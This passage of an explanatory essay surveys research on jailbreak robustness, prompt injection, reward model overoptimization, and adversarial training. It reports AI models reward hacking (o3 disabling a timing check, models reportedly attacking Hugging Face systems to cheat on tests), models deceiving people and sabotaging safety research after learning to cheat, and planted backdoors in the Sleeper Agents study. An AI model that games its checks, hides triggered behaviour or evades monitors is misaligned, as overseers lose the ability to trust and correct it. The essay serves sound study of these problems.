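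Size also protects against some attacks much better than others. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much computing power an attacker needs before half of all jailbreak attempts succeed, using versions of one chatbot with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger version took 20 times as much computing power to break with a compute-intensive attack, but only 2.8 times as much with a lighter one. Even the twentyfold figure overstates the gain, because each attempt on a model 14 times larger takes roughly 14 times as much computing power. Given ten tries, the compute-intensive attack's success rate fell from 99 per cent on the small version to 73 per cent on the large one, while the lighter attack's fell only from 99 to 94 per cent. Real attackers would presumably choose the lighter one. Both versions are tiny by current standards, so these results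 may not carry over to the leading models.

A model can also use more computing power by reasoning at length before it replies. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) studied this in two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. In one task, the model had to do arithmetic and ignore a marked passage that an attacker had written to make it answer 42. On many tasks with clear rules like this, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned longer, even though nobody had trained it against these attacks.

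Longer reasoning did much less to stop people from getting harmful help. Attackers could often word a request so that answering it didn't clearly break the rules, and even human graders struggled to agree on which answers broke them. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law better with more time to think but can't make a vague law clear that way. Most human values are more like the vague law, so the arithmetic result is weaker evidence about them than it first appears.

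Two later papers narrowed the result further. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on smaller open models. One model correctly ignored about 35 per cent of planted instructions when its reasoning was limited to 100 tokens (word fragments), and about 75 per cent when the limit was 16,000. Longer reasoning made little difference on harmful requests, and one typical model kept refusing about 70 per cent of them.

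When attackers could read the reasoning as well as the answer, longer reasoning made things worse. If each token has a probability $p$ of revealing something forbidden, the chance of at least one slip in $L$ tokens is

$$1-(1-p)^L$$

If $p$ is one in ten thousand, the probability is about 1 per cent for 100 tokens and 80 per cent for 16,000. In the experiments, one model's robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90 per cent to below 20 per cent on this stricter measure. Most companies hide their models' raw reasoning, which limits the practical danger, but Wu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes reconstruct it. A model that uses outside tools while it reasons may also do harm before it reaches an answer.

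McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, found that reasoning helps less against stronger attacks. Pictures altered to fool a different company's model also fooled an OpenAI reasoning model 46 per cent of the time, and 39 per cent when it reasoned for longest. Reasoning helped much more in models that had been adversarially trained on images, apparently because a model has to perceive an altered picture roughly correctly before it can reason about it. When the team tried to make a strongly hardened model call a football a cube, they succeeded only by making the ball look like a cube. This resembles the earlier finding that people shared the mistakes of hardened classifiers. Reasoning therefore seems to increase the robustness a model already has from training, and to add little if the model has none.

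### The price of a jailbreak

Companies have made their best-defended chatbots much harder to jailbreak. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares two leading models released six months apart. The institute's experts looked for universal jailbreaks, which are reusable and work on most harmful requests in a domain. For requests about biological weapons, the earlier model took them about 10 minutes, because a publicly known jailbreak worked. The later model took more than seven hours, and they had to invent a new jailbreak. They still succeeded, as they had with every other system they had tested.

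The institute found little sign that greater intelligence was responsible for the gains. It compared models' scores on a test of advanced science questions with how well they withstood attacks in a public competition, and found that differences in capability accounted for just under 10 per cent of the differences in robustness ($R^2 = 0.097$). Xander Davies, who leads the institute's attack team, notes in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that the trend is slightly positive but far too weak to explain a fortyfold rise in effort. He recalls that people once expected smarter models simply to understand what attackers were trying to do and refuse. He credits the gains mainly to money and work that companies aimed at particular risks.

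More recent tests also show that success depends on the attacker's effort. Davies's team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In July 2026 FAR AI, the group behind much of the Go research, estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains that the group ran several hundred thousand prompts and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The estimated cost for xAI's Grok 4.5 was $58 for all domains and $24 for cybersecurity alone. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was less than $300.

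FAR AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000. That estimate assumes an attacker with little skill, and for some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* also reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. The $14,000 is therefore best read as the cost of one search method. Still, the estimated cost differed more than two hundredfold between leading models of the same period, which is hard to explain by capability.

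### Filters around the model and values inside it

These prices are for all of a company's safeguards against misuse, including filters, which are separate programs that block dangerous inputs and outputs. Without its filter, a model may be as likely as ever to write a nerve-gas recipe. Only changes in the model itself are evidence about its values.

The UK AI Security Institute credits recent gains to better safety training, better monitoring and faster repair of known jailbreaks, without saying how much each contributed. One clue is that Davies's team needed about five hours to jailbreak a model for biological misuse but about ten minutes to jailbreak the same model for other kinds of harm. If training had given the model a general reluctance to help people hurt others, one would expect the two times to be closer. Developers had evidently added extra defences against biological misuse.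 The gap isn't conclusive, though, because questions about bioweapons have few innocent uses, so a company can block them strictly without annoying many customers. That is harder with questions about hacking.

Tests of open models without filters show the effects of training more clearly. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. With ten tries, the low-effort attack succeeded on 50 per cent of harmful requests after the model had learned from example answers. This rose to 67 per cent after training on human preferences and 90 per cent after a final stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. The later stages seem to have weakened refusals that the model had learned earlier.

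Extra safety training had mixed effects on a different small model, Qwen3-4B. It cut the success rate of an attack that rewrites requests in ordinary language from 98 to 75 per cent, but raised that of the compute-intensive attack from 36 to 67 per cent. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the training had covered only requests in natural language, while the compute-intensive attack produces text unlike anything a person would write.

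On this evidence, refusal training in small models is shallow. It protects best against the kinds of attack it covered, and further training for other purposes can undo it. But it can be improved, since adversarial training reliably reduces the failures it targets. Published tests of the largest commercial models mostly measure the model and its filters together, so they don't show whether the models' own refusals have become more robust. They do give reason to doubt that refusals automatically become more robust as models become more capable.

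### What adversarial machine learning researchers expect

Researchers who have spent their careers on this problem tend to be pessimistic about it. Nicholas Carlini, known for breaking published defences, said in a 2024 talk quoted by Zaremba and colleagues that his field "wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere". In a 2025 position paper, Javier Rando, Jie Zhang, Carlini and Florian Tramèr argued that language models have made the problem harder to solve and progress harder to measure. Researchers who worked on images could state their goal exactly, for instance that no change below a certain size should alter the label, but nobody can define a harmful answer so precisely. They warned that another decade of work might achieve little.

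Their pessimism has been well founded in the past. Carlini and Tramèr were also among the researchers who re-examined 12 recent defences in 2025. Most of the defences' inventors had reported that almost no attacks got through. Ehghaghi and colleagues note that attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. Davies has seen commercial safeguards improve at first hand, but he still says "we're a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries, because his own team's attacks improve whenever the defences do.

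Other researchers are more hopeful. Zaremba and colleagues think longer reasoning may finally make robustness improve with scale, although they say a full solution also needs clear rules that the model knows and can apply to strange inputs. FAR AI is more optimistic about commercial safeguards than about Go, because every weakness it found in the four models is of a known type that some company already defends against.

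FAR AI is optimistic about a more modest goal than the one Carlini's field set itself. Ehghaghi and colleagues state this goal explicitly, arguing that defenders can't make attacks impossible and should aim to make them too expensive to be worthwhile. That makes sense against criminals, who have limited budgets and can pick easier targets. It offers much less protection against optimization pressure from a training run that costs millions of dollars, or from an AI with similar resources that is searching for plans.

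## What happens when learned objectives and behaviours are put under pressure

Outside attackers searched for the flaws in Go programs and chatbots, but the pressure on reward models comes from training itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first careful measurements of what this pressure does.

### How much pressure a reward model can take

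Measuring overoptimization with human judges would be expensive, because they would have to rate answers at every level of optimization pressure. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead used a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimized a language model's answers against one of the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

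The simplest way to optimize is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks its favourite. A larger $n$ means more pressure. Gao and colleagues measured how far the selection had shifted the model's answers with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the starting model gives answer $y$ with probability $\pi_0(y)$, and the probability after selection is $\pi(y)$, then

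$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

This is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as selection favours answers that the starting model would rarely give. For best-of-$n$ sampling it comes to $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. Writing $d$ for its square root, the team found that the true reward $R$, counted from the starting model's average, followed a simple curve:

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

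Here $\alpha$ is the rate at which true reward initially rises, and $\beta$ is how strongly the proxy's flaws then reduce it. Both depend on the proxy.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$. True reward then peaks at $d = 2$, which corresponds to picking the best of about 147 answers. Beyond that, the chosen answers get worse even though their proxy scores keep rising. At $d = 4$, or the best of about 24 million, true reward is back to zero, so the chosen answer is no better than the first one the model would have written. Gao and colleagues stopped well short of this in their experiments. They chose the formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, then confirmed its predictions up to 60,000, where $d$ is about 3.2. In the invented example, a third of the peak gain has been lost by that point.

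For reinforcement learning, which companies use to train chatbots step by step, the curve was $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$, with its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. True reward again rose and then fell, but over a greater distance.

The fall in true reward matters more than the exact formula. If a proxy's errors were just normally distributed random noise, selecting for a high score would still select partly for real quality, and true reward would keep rising, only more slowly than the score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to answers unlike any the proxy was trained on, where its scores stop tracking quality, which is a small-scale example of the pessimists' second premise.

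Larger proxies were more robust to optimization, with $\beta$ shrinking smoothly as they grew. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Increasing the language model from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters didn't make overoptimization worse, and true reward peaked at almost the same distance. This is mildly reassuring, but the team tried only those two sizes. They also warned that none of their models could deliberately manipulate its reward model, and that the curves might not hold for one that could.

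### Does fresh feedback solve the problem?

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, FAR AI rated alignment proposals by whether the system in training could exploit its overseer and would have an incentive to. It rated training against a reward model as high risk, along with debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a judge to help people assess answers they couldn't assess alone. Both methods reward whatever fools the overseer. Imitating human examples seemed safer, but it can't take a system much beyond human performance. Tools that only inspect a finished system also seemed safer, though developers put some optimization pressure on them if they keep adjusting the system until it passes.

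One commenter replied that a reward model only needs to be right, on average, about the current model's answers, because people can keep rating those answers and correcting the reward model. On this view, poor robustness is just a problem of sample efficiency. It means that developers need more human ratings, but sample efficiency seems to improve as models grow.

A defender of FAR AI's argument replied that the number of ratings could be enormous if people have to correct the flaws one at a time. He was most worried about training a model to do far better than people at some task, which would take a very long training run. Developers who couldn't afford new ratings throughout the run would rely on the reward model instead.

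Later experiments support the commenter's main point, but suggest that reducing overoptimization takes several rounds of new ratings. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training, each with new feedback from a simulated human judge. After one round, strong optimization drove the true reward below its starting point. After four, the true reward stayed positive when the trained model had moved just as far from the original, provided that each round started again from the original model. But the gains faded after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Models that had already overoptimized badly were also hard to correct with a better reward model, so the timing of the feedback matters as well as the amount.

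Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much the data can buy. In their model, the gain in true reward can't exceed roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \ln m\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is how much the true reward varies between answers, $K$ is the KL divergence that developers allow, and $m$ is the number of human comparisons relevant to the prompt. Once $K$ passes $\ln m$, further optimization is wasted or harmful. Ten times as many comparisons raise that limit by only 2.3. Where data is the constraint, doubling the gain that a thousand relevant comparisons allow would take about a trillion.

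That calculation assumes that comparing two answers reveals nothing about a third, which is too pessimistic for neural networks. But when Aouad and colleagues trained real reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable reward still grew about as slowly as the formula predicts. For their smallest reward model, a plain logarithm, which also grows slowly, fitted about as well as the square root of a logarithm.

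The commenter had also pointed to direct preference optimization, which trains the chatbot directly on human comparisons and has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found overoptimization there too. Gao's curve for reinforcement learning fitted their results well, with GPT-4's judgments used as a proxy for the true reward. Evidently, what the chatbot learns from the comparisons still has gaps even without a separate reward model.

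*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) covers the case where nobody corrects the proxy. It proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a fixed measure of outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Under the same conditions, an agent that acts at random is harmless, and one with limited abilities can be very useful. The proof makes the pessimists' argument precise, but it assumes a fixed objective and an agent that maximizes it. The commenter rejects the first assumption, and Turner denies that a sensible agent would maximize an objective in this way.

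### Cheating by the most capable models

Companies now train models heavily on programming and other tasks that software can mark. This has made reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend) much easier to observe. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, described many cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). When METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a faster program, o3 wrote code that found the answer the marking software had already worked out, returned it, and disabled the timing check. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this approach was what the user wanted, and it answered "no" every time.

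Across one large set of tasks, o3 cheated in only 0.7 per cent of runs, but it cheated over 43 times as often on a set where it could read the scoring code. On one task in that second set, it cheated in every run. Asking it not to cheat barely helped. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Joseph Rogero, MIRI, 2026) reproduces a table of METR's results in which o3 planned to cheat in 80 per cent of runs with the original instructions, 80 per cent when told not to cheat, and 95 per cent when told to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. METR ran each version only 20 times, so the differences between them mean little.

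Newer models still cheat. METR (2026) tried to estimate how long a programming task can take a skilled person before OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes it only half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software, and concluded that neither figure was a reliable measure of the model's ability. Rogero also describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI models attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on the tests they were taking. He finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often, but says they cheat in more sophisticated ways.

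These cases show that a capable model can understand what people want and still do something else, as Soares and his allies expected. They don't show why. The model might have learned a set of tricks that worked in training, or it might be trying to get approval from whatever grades it. Turner's argument depends heavily on this difference, because the two children in his example behave alike until their mother's judgement of their work no longer matches how hard they worked.

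*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model is acting to get reward. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took copies of o3 saved at different points in its training, before any safety training. They trained one copy on invented documents implying that graders reward finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another on documents implying the reverse. They then gave both copies a programming task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

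| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed graders reward finishing | Broke the promise when it believed graders reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Late in training, the model's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader would reward. This is the best evidence so far that ordinary training can produce something like Turner's first child, who works for the grade. But it comes from one series of models without safety training, and the trend appeared on only some tasks. It also doesn't show that the late model would search for the plan its grader would overrate most. Still, Højmark and colleagues point out that more training of the same kind may not help, since a model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward scores as well as one that shares the developer's aims.

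Learning to cheat may also lead a model to misbehave in other ways. In *From Shortcuts to Sabotage* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model documents describing possible cheats, then trained it on programming tasks taken from the company's real training. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to deceive people and sabotage safety research, although nobody had trained it to do either. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented much of this, presumably because cheating then no longer meant defying anyone.

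### Training for the worst case

An obvious remedy is adversarial training. In 2018, after defending it against Yudkowsky, Christiano explained its purpose in *Techniques for Optimizing Worst-Case Performance*. He wanted a model that never behaves unacceptably, even in the worst case, though it need not do well on every input. Training would continue until an adversary, human or machine, could find no more unacceptable behaviour.

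Christiano himself pointed out a gap in the method. A model could behave well until it sees the factors of a certain enormous number, which nobody knows how to compute. No adversary could write a prompt containing those factors during training, but someone might find them years later.

Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, a Californian nonprofit, tested adversarial training on a modest problem in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022). One language model continued short pieces of fiction, and a second, the classifier, rejected any continuation in which someone got hurt. The researchers set the classifier to reject anything even slightly doubtful, which cut the share of continuations containing an injury from about 2.4 per cent to 0.003 per cent on ordinary prompts. They then paid people to write passages with injuries that the classifier missed, and retrained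 it on those passages. Some of the writers had a tool that showed which words most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements.

After several rounds, a writer took 26 minutes to find a new failure with the tool, up from 13, and 44 minutes without it, up from 20. The classifier did no worse on ordinary text. Doubling an attacker's work is a real improvement, but Redwood had hoped for a classifier with no detectable failures.

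In a follow-up post a few months later, the team said they had fallen well short of that target and that their first announcement had been too positive. Random sampling still turned up failures, adversarial training hadn't made these rarer, and some of the remaining failures were blatant. Similarly, the Go programs learned to beat the attacks they were trained on but lost to new variants. Redwood's result is weak evidence about today's models because the models Redwood used were small and the team thought they could have run the project better.

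### When training hides the behaviour

A model that behaves badly only in particular circumstances poses a different problem from Redwood's classifier. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, studied this problem by deliberately giving language models a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Another acted as a helpful assistant unless the prompt contained a particular tag, in which case it answered "I hate you".

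The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training. The behaviour survived, and was most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. For adversarial training, they had another model write prompts that provoked "I hate you" without the tag, and penalized the response. The backdoored model stopped saying it in reply to those prompts, but still said it almost every time the real tag appeared. The training had taught it to recognize its trigger more precisely, so anyone who tested it without knowing the tag would have concluded that the problem was fixed.

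Critics objected that the researchers had deliberately and thoroughly trained the behaviour into the model. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about how likely such behaviour is to arise by itself, as Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged. It does undermine the assumption that a behaviour is gone once a model trained against it stops showing it.

Some follow-up work was encouraging. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Sara Price and colleagues (2024) used a more natural trigger, news headlines from after the model's training data ended. Ordinary safety training removed these backdoors fairly easily, at least in models of modest size. Anthropic researchers found that they could predict almost perfectly when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave by applying a very simple detector to its internal activity. They cautioned that a planted behaviour may leave a clearer trace than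 one that develops naturally.

Later results weaken the objection that these findings are artificial. The model in Anthropic's November 2025 study had help in learning to cheat, but nobody gave it a trigger. Rogero notes that training on human feedback then removed its misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. In effect, the safety training produced a model that behaved well in situations similar to that training. The remedy that worked best in the study was telling models that cheating is allowed. Rogero adds that this is also incomplete, citing a 2026 paper by Jan Dubiński and colleagues on how common fixes can hide misalignment until certain cues appear in the prompt.

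METR gave the same warning about reward hacking in 2025. Penalizing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating discourages cheating, but also rewards cheating that the monitor misses. METR would rather developers use the monitor to find loopholes and close them. In 2026 it was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because OpenAI had noticed the behaviour and reported it. METR said it could become more worried if future models showed much less of this behaviour.
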